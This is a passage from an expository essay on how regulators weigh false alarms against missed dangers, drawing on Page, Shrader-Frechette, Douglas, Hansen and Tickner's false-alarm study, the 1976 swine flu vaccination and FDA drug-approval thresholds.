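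Courts can also miscalculate the probability. Suppose the woman argues that the evidence shows an 80 percent chance that the drug causes birth defects, the manufacturer argues for 20 percent, and the court finds the manufacturer slightly more believable. If the court adopts his figure, he wins, because 20 percent is below the threshold. But since it finds the two sides almost equally believable, it should put the chance at about 45 percent, which is above the threshold, so he should lose.

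Page noticed that a related mistake makes courts too lax when the harm is severe compared with the benefit. Suppose a chemical's possible harm is 100 times its benefit, so a court should rule against it if the probability of harm is above 1 percent. A judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that this probability is only 0.1 percent, and a 40 percent chance that it is 5 percent. She can truthfully say that it is more likely than not to be below the threshold, but her average estimate is about 2 percent, so she should rule against the chemical.

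*A Framework for Unreasonable Risk in the Toxic Substances Control Act* (Page, 1981), written while Page worked at the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), applied the approach to American chemicals law. Under the Act, the agency can require tests once it finds that a chemical "may present an unreasonable risk", but it can regulate only after finding that the chemical does or will present one. Officials therefore have one threshold for gathering information and a higher one for acting, like the doctors in Pauker and Kassirer's method. Page expected officials to face "zero-infinity" dilemmas, in which the probability of harm is close to zero but the possible loss is enormous, and to have only tests of low statistical power. Because information is costly, Page thought they could sometimes make either finding without knowing very much. He also said that a complete definition of unreasonable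 risk would have to consider equity as well as expected cost.

### Protecting the public first

The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette took up those questions of equity in 1991. She calls the risk of a false alarm "industry risk" and the risk of a miss "public risk", after the people she expects to suffer from each. She thinks the experts who assess technologies usually guard against false alarms, partly from scientific habit and partly because many have close ties to the industry whose products they judge.

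She rejects both pure science and criminal law as models for these decisions. Scientists are slow to announce an effect because they want to keep errors out of the body of knowledge. That makes sense in a laboratory, but a decision about what people will breathe or eat must also respect their welfare and rights. Criminal courts protect the accused as the weaker party, but in decisions about chemicals, she argues, the weaker party is the public. People living near a factory have less money than its owner and know less about its emissions, and if they get cancer, they have to prove what caused it. Wrongly clearing a chemical may kill some of them, while wrongly banning it mainly costs industry money. She concludes that regulators should protect the public for the same reason that courts protect defendants.

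Shrader-Frechette gives eight arguments for putting the public first. Five concern the kind of harm people face. She holds that protecting people from harm is more basic than giving them new benefits, and that industry should bear most of the risk because it receives most of the benefit. She also argues that the public needs more help because it often learns of a hazard late. In Michigan, for example, a toxic flame retardant called PBB accidentally got into cattle feed. There was strong evidence of contamination by September 1973, but state officials denied the farmers' claims, and even the local papers published no detailed articles for another two years. By her account, nine million people ate contaminated meat.

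Her fourth argument is that people have a right to bodily security. No payment can compensate the dead, so a company should not expose people to a risk of death without their free and informed consent. Her fifth is that nobody may use some people for the benefit of others. If a company wants to expose its neighbours to danger for the sake of the economy, it should have to prove that doing so benefits everyone, including the neighbours.

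Shrader-Frechette's other three arguments are about who should decide. She thinks companies need the consent of the people they put at risk, just as doctors need patients' consent before experimenting on them. She also argues that experts who overrule a cautious public cannot claim to be saving people from their own folly, because the public asked for more protection than the experts are giving. Finally, she argues that officials who ignore public fears risk provoking unrest, as in the long dispute over the Seabrook nuclear plant in New Hampshire.

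Most of these considerations would matter even if the two errors were equally harmful. Page's calculation gives an injury the same weight whether the victim chose the risk or a neighbour imposed it. Many people think this difference matters, and it distinguishes the nausea drug from a polluting factory. A woman who knows about the suspected danger can refuse the drug, though her child has no say. Someone living downwind of a factory can avoid the pollution only by moving. But consent is hard to require strictly, because if everyone exposed to any risk had to agree to it, one objector among thousands could close a factory or stop a road or a hospital incinerator. Shrader-Frechette avoids this result by treating her arguments as a presumption that evidence in a particular case can overturn. In effect, she puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to expose the public to the risk.

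Shrader-Frechette departs furthest from Page when nobody can estimate the probability of a disaster. Page would have the regulator make her best judgement and compare expected costs. Shrader-Frechette would have the regulator choose the option whose worst result is least bad, a rule known as maximin. For the nausea drug, the worst result of selling is a net loss of $700 million and the worst result of withdrawing it is a loss of $300 million. A regulator following maximin would therefore withdraw the drug, whether the chance of birth defects was nearer one in two or one in a million.

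Shrader-Frechette defends the rule by pointing to how badly experts have misjudged small risks. Assessors had called an accident like Chernobyl highly improbable. Experts had also said it was harmless to X-ray customers' feet for shoe fittings or to watch atomic bomb tests from close range. That record gives a regulator good reason to distrust an expert who puts the chance of harm at one in a million, but she can respond by using a higher figure. Even if the expert is wrong by a factor of 10,000, the chance is 1 percent, still far below the nausea drug's threshold of 30 percent. Comparing worst cases also gives no clear answer when every option could end in disaster. The legal scholar Sunstein (2003), in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, calls the strongest form of precaution "paralyzing" for this reason.

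### Who pays for a mistaken ban

The contrast with criminal law depends on Shrader-Frechette's claim that a mistaken ban costs industry money and does little other harm. That is not true of the nausea drug in Page's example, where a woman pays $20 for relief that she values at $50 and the manufacturer only covers its costs. The $300 million benefit therefore goes entirely to the patients, and they lose it if a court wrongly drives the drug off the market. Since a false alarm harms pregnant women and a miss harms both them and their children, choosing between the errors requires comparing what each does to the same families. The public's greater vulnerability relative to the manufacturer doesn't help with that comparison.

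A ban can also lead people to use something just as bad. Shrader-Frechette's own example is the fungicide ethylene dibromide (EDB), which American assessors had identified as a carcinogen by 1973. Regulation took more than a decade, and in the meantime EDB appeared in bread, flour and cereals. Assessors predicted that it could cause up to 200,000 cancers a year. As soon as the EPA announced limits, food companies switched to methyl bromide, an unregulated close chemical relative that she considered almost certainly highly carcinogenic.

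She uses the story to condemn slow regulation, and the delay is hard to defend. But if she is right about methyl bromide, the limits on EDB prevented far fewer cancers than the prediction suggests. The threshold depends on how much harm a precaution actually averts, so regulators can't set it without some idea of what people will use instead. The National Academies chapter likewise says that cautious risk estimates protect people only if regulators can remove a hazard without creating significant new ones.

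Shrader-Frechette's premise fits better when the people exposed benefit little from the hazard. In 1987 the EPA proposed limits on emissions from the coke ovens at steel mills, which can cause lung cancer in workers and nearby residents. Assessors working for the steel industry replied that the limits would be expensive and weaken the industry. They also argued that even at the agency's upper estimate of one extra cancer for every 1,000 residents over their lifetimes, the emissions would raise the cancer rate by only 2 percent, too little for epidemiologists to detect. Shrader-Frechette answered that the government usually regulates risks above one death in a million, a threshold a thousand times lower than the risk the industry wanted residents to accept.

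### What a study can miss

She also called it "simply false" that epidemiologists could not detect such an increase. The industry's assessors were closer to the truth on this point. If one extra cancer per 1,000 people is a 2 percent increase, about 50 in every 1,000 would have had the disease anyway. To detect a change from 50 to 51, with a 5 percent chance of each kind of error, researchers would have to follow about a million exposed people and a million unexposed people for life. Regulators normally estimate a one-in-a-million risk by extrapolating from the effects of much higher doses.

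If a million people were exposed at that level, the coke ovens would cause cancer in a thousand of them, yet a competent study could still find no significant effect. The European Environment Agency warns that people may mistake such a result for evidence of safety.

Laboratory studies have the same problem. Douglas (2000) notes in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that most animal studies use only 50 to 100 animals at each dose. Suppose that 10 percent of untreated rats develop tumours and that a chemical raises this to 22 percent. If investigators compare 50 treated rats with 50 untreated ones and allow a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, they will miss the increase about half the time. With 200 rats in each group, they would miss it only 5 percent of the time. But Douglas cites a 1996 estimate that a two-year study with just four groups of 50 rats cost about $3 million. No affordable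 number of rats would reveal an increase from 10 to 10.1 percent, which could mean thousands of deaths in a human population.

The philosopher Carl Cranor accepts that scientists have a reason to be strict about false alarms. *Regulating Toxic Substances* (1993) explains that researchers build on accepted results, so one false finding can lead to more. But the same strictness leads them to classify more carcinogens as harmless, which a regulator cannot treat as secondary. According to Douglas, Cranor estimates that such misses cost society more than false alarms do and argues that the usual statistical assumptions have produced too many misses.

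Adelman proposes a technical remedy, equivalence testing, in which investigators assume that a chemical is harmful and clear it only if the data reject that assumption. They must first decide how large an effect counts as harmful. Suppose they choose an increase of ten percentage points in the tumour rate, again with 50 rats in each group and tumours in 10 percent of untreated animals. Even a completely harmless chemical would then fail the test about half the time. Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the manufacturer, as Page and Shrader-Frechette might wish, but with so few animals it replaces many misses with false alarms. The manufacturer would, however, have a reason to pay for a larger study, which it lacks when a weak study counts in its favour.

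### Three readings of the same livers

Douglas found that investigators sometimes disagree even about the tumour counts on which all these calculations depend. Her example is a study of dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, that Richard Kociba and other toxicologists at Dow Chemical published in 1978. They gave rats dioxin for two years and examined slides of their livers, and regulators relied heavily on the results when setting limits. Robert Squire re-examined the slides of the female rats for the EPA in 1980, and seven pathologists did so again in 1990 at the request of the paper industry. The number of rats with liver tumours changed each time, although the slides were the same.

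| Daily dose (billionths of a gram per kilogram of body weight) | 1978, Dow | 1980, for the EPA | 1990, for the paper industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9 of 86 | 16 of 86 | 2 of 86 |
| 1 | 3 of 50 | 8 of 50 | 1 of 50 |
| 10 | 20 of 50 | 27 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| 100 | 34 of 50 | 33 of 47 | 18 of 50 |

All three readings show significantly more tumours at the two higher doses, so dioxin caused liver tumours in these rats whichever reading is used. But at the middle dose, the tumour rate was 35 percentage points higher than in untreated rats in the EPA's reading and 16 points higher in the paper industry's. Maine relaxed its dioxin regulation after the 1990 reading.

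The EPA's reading found the most tumours at every dose except the highest, and the paper industry's found the fewest at every dose, which invites suspicion of bias. But pathologists had also adopted a new system for classifying liver abnormalities in the mid-1980s, so the lower counts in 1990 may partly reflect changed definitions. Even with the new system, the seven pathologists disagreed about some slides and classified those by majority vote.

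Douglas argues that a pathologist who faces a borderline slide must consider the consequences of a mistake. Calling every doubtful growth harmless will make dioxin look safer than it may be, and regulators may then allow too much exposure, while calling every doubtful growth cancerous may lead companies to pay for controls that nobody needs. The philosopher Carl Hempel gave the name "inductive risk" to the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis. He thought a scientist's values could help decide how much evidence to demand for a hypothesis, but could not count as evidence for it. Douglas applies this idea to every stage of a study, from choosing the significance level to classifying a slide.

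Hiding from the pathologists which rats received dioxin would not fully solve the problem. Douglas favours blinding where it works, because it stops people from seeing what they want to see. But dioxin had visibly damaged many of the livers at the two higher doses, and an experienced pathologist could recognise those slides under the microscope. Most of the borderline growths were also on those slides, so a strict or lenient reader would affect the results for treated rats more. If borderline growths had been equally common in treated and untreated rats, the difference between the groups would have stayed roughly the same.

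The pathologists' counts also left open whether small doses cause cancer. All three readings show slightly lower tumour rates at the lowest dose than among the untreated rats, but fifty rats are far too few to rule out a small effect. Toxicologists have traditionally assumed that every poison has a safe dose. Research on radiation, however, showed that a single damaged cell can grow into a tumour, so some cancer risk may remain however small the dose. The choice between these views matters because investigators usually set their doses a factor of ten apart. If they miss a real effect at one dose and declare it safe, the official safe dose will be at least ten times too high.

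### Who should set the threshold

The philosopher Richard Rudner argued in 1953 that scientists cannot avoid such judgements. No evidence proves a hypothesis with certainty, so a scientist who accepts one must have decided that the evidence was strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They should report how probable each one is and leave the decision to the people who will act on it.

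Jeffrey's proposal fits the threshold formula well. The toxicologist supplies the probability of danger, and the regulator, who answers to the public, judges how bad each of the two errors would be. Douglas objects to this division of labour for two reasons. First, people treat what scientists say as authoritative and act on it, so scientists share responsibility for the foreseeable results of their mistakes. Second, before toxicologists can report a probability, they have to make many judgements that the regulator never sees. To calculate a tumour rate, for example, someone must first decide whether each growth is a tumour.

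Scientists can make some of those judgements visible. The seven pathologists could have published their votes on every slide, and a statistician could then have calculated the risk twice, once with all the doubtful growths counted as tumours and once with none. The regulator would then have known whether her decision depended on the disputed slides. Scientists can't do this for every choice in a long study, so Douglas is right that some value judgements will remain. That is a reason to report the important ones openly, but it doesn't show that the pathologist should settle them according to her own view of dioxin regulation.

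Hidden caution also causes trouble because several people may add it in turn. In the 1980s, according to the National Academies chapter, the EPA's cancer assessors based their upper estimates on the most sensitive sex, strain and species of animal, and often counted benign tumours. If a pathologist doubles the apparent risk by counting every doubtful growth, an assessor doubles it again by choosing the most sensitive species, and another cautious assumption doubles it a third time, the regulator receives an estimate eight times as high as she would otherwise have seen. She may then apply a low threshold to it, believing that nobody has yet allowed for the harm of a miss. Under Page's rule, she would weigh the harm of a false alarm against the harm of a miss only once, using the best available estimate of the probability.

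Mayo (1988), in *Toward a More Objective Understanding of the Evidence of Carcinogenic Risk*, distinguishes assessing a risk from evaluating it. Evaluating a risk means deciding how important it is and what to do about it, which she says requires explicit social, ethical and economic judgements. Her example is formaldehyde. The EPA completed a long assessment of its risk in February 1981, and the agency's staff then recommended giving the chemical priority because there "may be a reasonable basis to conclude" that it posed a significant risk of widespread harm.

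Even if Douglas is right that values affect the assessment too, people with different values can check much of it. Two toxicologists who disagree about regulating formaldehyde can agree that a study had only a 50% chance of detecting a doubling of the tumour rate, and leave the agency to decide whether an undetected doubling would matter. The words "may be" and "reasonable basis" also make the low threshold public, so a manufacturer who thinks it too low knows what to challenge.

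## Alleged false alarms in regulation and the 1976 swine flu vaccination

Page's case for a low threshold depends on his claim that missing a dangerous chemical usually does far more harm than restricting a safe one. The law professor Frank Cross objected in *Paradoxical Perils of the Precautionary Principle* (1996) that Page had asserted this without proving it. Cross argued that false alarms also damage people's health by driving them to riskier substitutes and using up money that could have protected them from something worse. If he is right, lowering the threshold causes some deaths while preventing others, and it may cause more than it prevents.

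### The case against caution

A substitute can cancel the benefit of a precaution, as when limits on EDB led food companies to switch to a close chemical relative. Some evidence for the diversion of money comes from the EPA. Sunstein (2001), in *The Laws of Fear*, describes a late-1980s project that compared the public's ranking of environmental health risks with that of the agency's experts. The public's top five included radioactive waste, nuclear accidents, industrial pollution of waterways and hazardous waste sites, none of which the experts considered a high risk. The public put indoor radon and indoor air pollution last, while the experts rated both high. The agency noted with concern that its policies and budget seemed to follow the public's ranking.

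This suggests that the EPA was spending money on the wrong risks, but a higher standard of evidence would not have fixed that. An agency that neglects radon is missing a danger, so it needs to act sooner on radon as well as later on some other risk.

The harm from this diversion depends on the budget, according to the National Academy of Engineering's *Resource Constraints and Risk Management* (1986). If officials decide case by case how much to spend, cautious estimates reduce risk but increase spending. If the total is limited, money spent on a trivial danger is not available for a serious one. Suppose an agency can afford only one of two programmes. On the best estimates, the first would save 10 lives and the second 40. But the evidence about the first is so poor that it might save as many as 100, while the second could save 60 at most. An agency that goes by the highest plausible figures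 will choose the first programme and can expect to save 30 fewer lives. The ranking changes because upper estimates exaggerate most where the evidence is weakest; exaggerating every danger by the same factor would leave it unchanged.

According to *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management*, cautious estimates generally protect people only if a miss does far more harm than a false alarm, precautions do not take resources from better uses, and regulators can remove a hazard without creating significant new ones. Cross's objections cover all three assumptions.

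The assumption about unequal harm is especially doubtful when the errors are small. Page treated a chemical as either dangerous or safe, but regulators more often decide how much of it to allow. At the best limit, the cost of a slightly stricter rule equals the value of the health it would protect. *Dealing with Uncertainty About Risk in Risk Management* explains that a small error in either direction therefore does little harm, and about the same amount. If the loss grows with the square of the error, a limit that is off by one unit does a hundredth of the damage of one that is off by ten. Large errors can still be very unequal, and according to the chapter, biotechnology and climate change may be exceptions to its argument. Partial limits are also easier to justify than bans, because people give up the least valuable uses of a chemical first.

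Cross thinks precaution pushes regulators in the wrong direction, but Sunstein thinks that in its strongest form it gives them no direction at all. In 1998 a group of scientists, officials and activists adopted a strong version, the Wingspread Declaration. It calls for precautions whenever an activity threatens health or the environment, even if nobody has fully established cause and effect, and puts the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. But bans and delays can threaten health too. A regulator who must avoid every such threat can neither approve a nuclear plant, because it might leak, nor refuse it, because the coal plant that replaces it will pollute the air.

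Sunstein thinks the principle seems to give guidance only because people overlook some of the risks. They dislike a loss more than they value an equal gain, so they notice what a new technology might destroy and neglect what it might provide. They also tend to assume that nature is benign, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. Sunstein accepts that even a low risk can justify regulation, citing the large sums governments spend to prevent terrorism. His objection therefore defeats a rule that forbids all risk, but not Page's rule, which compares the expected harm on both sides.

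### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

Cross and Sunstein explain how false alarms could do harm, but not how often regulators raise them. When the European Environment Agency prepared a report in 2001 on hazards that governments had ignored, the report's editors invited industry representatives to submit examples of unnecessary precaution, but received no suitable ones. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) searched more widely for *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. They searched the literature for terms such as "over-regulation" and "health scares", and interviewed experts from universities, industry, campaign groups and think tanks. They found 88 alleged false alarms, most of them in a handful of books by critics of regulation.

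A case counted as a regulatory false alarm only if regulators suspected a risk and acted to reduce it, and later evidence showed with "high confidence" that the activity did not pose that risk. The researchers took this phrase from a scale used in climate science, where it means a confidence of 67 to 95 percent. Bans, restrictions and warning labels counted as action, but a decision to do more research did not. To judge the evidence, the researchers looked first for reviews by international bodies, then for reviews by national agencies, and turned to journals if they found neither. When expert bodies disagreed, they usually rejected the case, unless most scientists in the field accepted an explanation that supported it.

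In 2013, Hansen and Tickner updated the study for the European Environment Agency and published the full list in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*.

| How the researchers classified the case | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 | Acid rain |
| The evidence was still undecided | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Regulators never acted | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics had considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
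| Reducing one risk could increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin |

Saccharin, an artificial sweetener, caused bladder cancer in rats, so from 1977 American manufacturers had to print a warning on products containing it. Most scientists now think it does not have this effect in people. Another of the four cases concerned southern corn leaf blight, a crop disease. In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided to have more corn planted because it feared a repeat of the previous year's devastation. The blight returned but was much less destructive, probably because the weather had changed.

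Irradiating food kills bacteria and insects, but the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) withdrew its approval for irradiated canned bacon in 1968, after animals fed irradiated food had produced fewer surviving young. The agency was reluctant to approve other uses until the 1980s, after the World Health Organization had reviewed the research and found irradiated food safe to eat. The last of the four cases was the American campaign against swine flu in 1976.

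Hansen and colleagues concluded that concerns about false alarms are not a reasonable argument against applying the precautionary principle in future.

### How much the count proves

The study discredits the lists it drew on, which included acid rain, the destruction of the ozone layer, global warming, and lung cancer from second-hand smoke as examples of needless alarm. But it cannot show that false alarms are rare. Critics chose the 88 cases because they made good stories, so four in 88 is not an estimate of how often precaution goes wrong. Estimating that would require following up a sample of all precautionary regulations. Hansen and Tickner also call false alarms "few and far between" compared with misses, but the misses they have in mind come largely from case studies that the European Environment Agency chose because governments had failed to act.

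If the products in all 32 undecided cases were harmless, the list would contain 36 false alarms and 28 real risks. If they were all dangerous, it would contain four false alarms and 60 real risks.

Some of these cases may never be settled, because harmlessness is hard to establish. When Hansen and Tickner wrote, the World Health Organization's cancer agency had put only one substance in its category "probably not carcinogenic to humans". Once a product is off the market, its manufacturer has little reason to pay for more studies, and researchers have no current users whose health they could follow. Hansen and Tickner note that saccharin and food irradiation are often described as among the most tested hazards, so perhaps researchers recognised these false alarms only because testing continued. The National Academy of Engineering also points to a political reason. People tend to lose sight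 of a danger that an agency has controlled too strictly, even though society keeps paying for the controls, while a danger controlled too loosely may produce visible victims.

The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox thought the researchers had been too quick to call risks real. In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) complains that they treated deliberately high regulatory estimates as true values and took statistical associations that were still in dispute as proof of cause. For dioxin, he adds, they accepted an assumption about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence of a real danger. He argues that even a nonexistent risk could count as real by such criteria. Hansen and colleagues replied in the same journal. In 2013, Hansen and Tickner accepted that other researchers might sort some cases differently, but they stood by their main finding.

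One entry on the list shows why the classification is open to dispute. In 1998, officials in Sydney told residents to boil their drinking water after tests appeared to show enormous numbers of a parasite in the supply, which served three million people. Scientists have since disagreed about whether the parasites were there or the laboratory had made a mistake, but they agree that illness did not rise. Hansen and Tickner count this as a real risk. It may have been one, if boiling kept people well, but it could equally have been a false alarm.

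The classification also leaves out much of Cross's complaint. Hansen and Tickner put DDT and malaria among the real risks, but the critics complained that restricting DDT allowed malaria to return, which could be true even if DDT is dangerous. The six cases where reducing one risk could increase another do not count as false alarms either, though this is the harm from substitutes that Cross described. Regulators can sometimes avoid that harm. Nitrites protect cured meat from the bacteria that cause botulism, but they can also form carcinogens in the body. In 1978 the US Department of Agriculture ordered producers to use less nitrite and to add vitamin C or a similar compound, which blocks the carcinogens from forming. Nitrite residues eventually fell to about a fifth of their former level, and the meat remained as well protected against botulism as before.

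Restricting the study to government action also excludes cases in which the public acted on a false alarm and regulators did not. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested a link between autism and the MMR vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella. Many British parents refused the vaccine, although health agencies continued to recommend it and large studies found no link. It is fair to leave this case out of a count of regulators' mistakes, but it harmed children's health, so any estimate of the harm done by false alarms has to include it.

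Hansen and Tickner argue that the harm from the four genuine false alarms was mainly economic, and that all four led to useful research or innovation. Some of these benefits are doubtful. They credit the saccharin warning with encouraging companies to develop other sweeteners, but these were more expensive, and companies had little reason to develop them when saccharin already worked. They also say that the delay over irradiation had little effect on consumers, since better hygiene can make food safe too. Yet they cite an estimate that irradiating 10 percent of American poultry would save up to $50 million a year. People who got food poisoning from untreated chicken had no way of knowing that irradiation could have prevented it.

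Neither side in this argument is impartial. Tickner had co-edited a book in 1999 on how to put the precautionary principle into practice, and the European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, from the same volume as the 2013 update, attributes much of the opposition to "vested interests". The critics who compiled the original lists were also arguing a case. With the full list, readers can at least check the classifications themselves.

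### Rare dangers and second tests

Most warnings of a rare danger are false even when the test is good, as with the inspector's warnings, so it would be surprising if regulators raised very few false alarms. An agency that screens for rare hazards and almost never raises a false alarm is probably demanding very strong evidence, and so missing many real dangers. Hansen and Tickner themselves think that scientists' habits, industry pressure and slow legal procedures have made agencies concentrate on avoiding false alarms. If they are right, the low count comes from regulators who were not being very precautionary. We can't use it to predict how many false alarms there would be if regulators lowered their thresholds, so it doesn't support the conclusion that critics have nothing to fear from wider use of the precautionary principle.

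Frequent false alarms can also make people careless. In Walkerton, a small town in Ontario, tests had repeatedly found bacteria in the treated water, but neither the operators nor the regulators made sure it was properly disinfected. Manure from a nearby farm got into the supply in May 2000, and the water killed seven people and made more than 2,000 ill.

Suppose another town tests its drinking water every day, and the water is dangerous on one day in 5,000. If the test detects 99 percent of dangerous days and gives a false alarm on 1 percent of safe ones, the town can expect about 50 false alarms for each real one. It can respond to a first alarm with a cheap measure, such as adding extra chlorine, and test the water again, rather than ignore every alarm or close the waterworks each time. It can save its most disruptive measures for water that fails both tests. If the second test is independent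 of the first and equally good, only about a third of double alarms will be false, although the town will miss 2 percent of dangerous days instead of 1 percent.

### The swine flu decision

In late January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with a new strain of influenza, and one of them died after a forced march. The virus resembled the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. Hansen and Tickner's account of what followed relies largely on the review that Richard Neustadt and Harvey Fineberg wrote for the US health department in 1978.

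Officials at the Center for Disease Control (CDC) had several reasons to expect an epidemic the next winter. New strains typically appeared in a few people at the end of one flu season and spread widely in the next, and scientists knew of no new strain that had failed to cause a major epidemic. One theory held that dangerous strains returned every sixty or seventy years. Another held that major epidemics came every eleven years, as they had in 1946, 1957 and 1968. Some took this to mean that one was due in 1977, although the pattern points to 1979.

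In March, most members of the CDC's advisory committee wanted to produce vaccine for the whole population and start vaccinating as soon as possible. The agency's director, David Sencer, recommended that the federal government buy 200 million doses and let the states organise the vaccinations. President Gerald Ford consulted leading experts on 24 March, and they unanimously backed the plan. He asked Congress for $135 million and later explained, "I think you ought to gamble on the side of caution."

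The arithmetic supported him, at least against doing nothing. The pandemic of 1957 had killed about 70,000 Americans and cost the economy $7 billion, and that of 1968 had killed about 33,000 and cost $3.9 billion. Since the government would spend the $135 million whether or not the flu came, the programme was worthwhile if the probability of a pandemic exceeded the programme's cost divided by the loss it would prevent. If the vaccine prevented the entire loss, that threshold was about 2 percent for a pandemic like that of 1957 and 3.5 percent for one like that of 1968. If it prevented only half the loss, the thresholds were twice as high. Given what officials knew about new strains, they could reasonably have put the chance higher than that.

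British researchers gave the virus to six volunteers, four of whom developed minor symptoms, and concluded that a pandemic was very unlikely. A study of monkeys in the United States also suggested that the virus caused only mild disease. The programme went ahead, and about 40 million people received the vaccine.

Doctors then began to report cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease had affected about one in every 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people, compared with fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. The agency suspended the programme, and swine flu did not reappear anywhere in the world that winter. Federal and local governments had spent about $125 million on the campaign, and they faced more than 4,100 lawsuits, which probably cost the federal government another $100 million.

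### Making the vaccine and waiting

In March, one member of the advisory committee had proposed that the government make the vaccine but store it until there was a clearer sign of a pandemic, because he was wary of injecting foreign material into 200 million people. The committee never properly discussed this. By some accounts, Sencer and a few members considered it during a break and rejected it because too many people might fall ill or die while the vaccine was being distributed.

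Storing the vaccine would have separated the decision to make it from the decision to inject it. A government that makes vaccine it never needs loses money, but vaccinating people who never needed protection leaves some of them with irreversible injuries. Production took months, so it had to start early, but officials could have delayed the injections while they learned more about the virus.

Whether they should have waited depends on how many lives the delay would have cost. Let *p* be the probability of a pandemic, *S* the number of people the vaccine would kill, and *D* the number of extra deaths if vaccination started only after a second outbreak. If the pandemic comes, people get the vaccine under either plan, so waiting avoids the deaths from side effects only if it doesn't come. Counting deaths alone, waiting is better when

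(1 − *p*) × *S* > *p* × *D*.

At the rates the CDC observed, vaccinating all 200 million Americans would have led to between 1,000 and 2,000 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome. If patients died at the same rate as in the first reports, at most about 110 would have died. With a 2 percent chance of a pandemic, waiting would have been better as long as the delay led to fewer than about 5,400 additional deaths if a pandemic came. With a 10 percent chance, the limit drops to about 1,000 deaths, or 3 percent of the deaths in the 1968 flu pandemic.

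Sencer's objection was stronger than it looks in hindsight. In 1957 the flu arrived earlier than expected, when health workers had given only about a quarter of the doses, and in 1968 experts recognised too late that a new strain had made the existing vaccines ineffective. Hansen and Tickner classify the 1976 programme as a false alarm, but they doubt that it was clearly the wrong decision given what was known at the time.

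But nobody knew in March how dangerous the vaccine was, which was a reason to go slowly. Officials could have sent doses to the states, prepared clinics to begin vaccinating within days of a second outbreak, and meanwhile offered the vaccine to elderly people, who are the most likely to die of flu. If Guillain-Barré syndrome was as common a side effect among them as among other recipients, the first two million vaccinations would have produced 10 to 20 cases, when doctors would normally expect two at most. That might have alerted the CDC before it had vaccinated 40 million people.

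When the agency suspended the programme in December, it kept the option of resuming if swine flu appeared. This was close to what the committee member had proposed nine months earlier.

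## Drug approval: when both errors cost lives

A drug regulator can err by approving a drug that harms patients or does nothing for them, which is a miss, or by withholding or delaying one that works, which is a false alarm. A useless drug is dangerous even if it is only mildly toxic, because patients suffer its side effects without benefit and may give up a treatment that would have helped.

Statisticians who test a drug usually take "this drug does not work" as their null hypothesis, so a type I error means approving an ineffective drug. In a toxicologist's study, a type I error is usually a false alarm about a harmless chemical. The conventional 5 percent limit on type I errors therefore makes regulators slow to approve a medicine and scientists slow to condemn a chemical.

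### Thalidomide and the 1962 law

The West German company Grünenthal began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries prescribed it for morning sickness. About 10,000 children were born with missing or shortened limbs and other defects before companies withdrew it, mostly in late 1961. At the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the reviewer Frances Kelsey kept asking for better evidence of safety and never approved the drug. But the American manufacturer had already given samples to doctors, and the FDA later counted 17 affected children in the United States.

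Under a 1938 law, companies had to show only that a drug was safe, and they could start selling it after a fixed period unless the FDA objected. In 1962 Congress made them wait for approval and required "substantial evidence" that the drug worked. Kelsey had kept thalidomide out under the old law, on safety grounds. The new evidence requirement addressed the separate problem of patients paying for drugs that did nothing.

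In *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973), the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the law had harmed those patients. The number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before 1962 to about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier pattern to predict how many would have appeared without the law, and attributed the whole shortfall to the law. He also concluded from sales that few of the earlier drugs had been useless, so the law had little waste to prevent. He estimated that the net loss to consumers was equivalent to a 5 to 10 percent tax on their drug spending.

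Critics pointed out that the decline had started before 1962 and that other countries had one too. The economists Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found in 1978 that the number of new drugs per dollar of research had fallen roughly sixfold in the United States during the 1960s, but also about threefold in Britain, which did not yet require proof of effectiveness. Peltzman's count of lost drugs also gave a slight variation on an existing drug the same weight as a breakthrough. Sales are also poor evidence that a drug works, since the FDA reviewed 3,443 products from before the law and found 1,051 of them ineffective. The law probably delayed or prevented some good drugs, but fewer than Peltzman thought, and it removed more bad ones.

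### Putting a price on each error

The FDA normally asks for the same statistical evidence whether a drug treats a mild illness or a fatal one. Kennedy-Shaffer (2017), in *When the Alpha is the Omega*, traces how the 5 percent level became central to the agency's decisions and defends it as a useful tool. In a drug trial, this level gives a useless drug a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to work and a 2.5 percent chance of appearing to do harm. Researchers also commonly accept a 20 percent chance of missing a drug that works. *Reinterpretation of the results of randomized clinical trials* takes the ratio of 5 to 20 percent to mean that researchers consider missing a drug that works only a quarter as serious as approving one that doesn't.

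In *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?* (2019), Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat calculated what the significance level should be for each of 25 deadly diseases. They found that it should be between 23.9 and 27.8 percent for pancreatic cancer, about ten times the usual 2.5 percent, but only 1.2 to 1.5 percent for prostate cancer.

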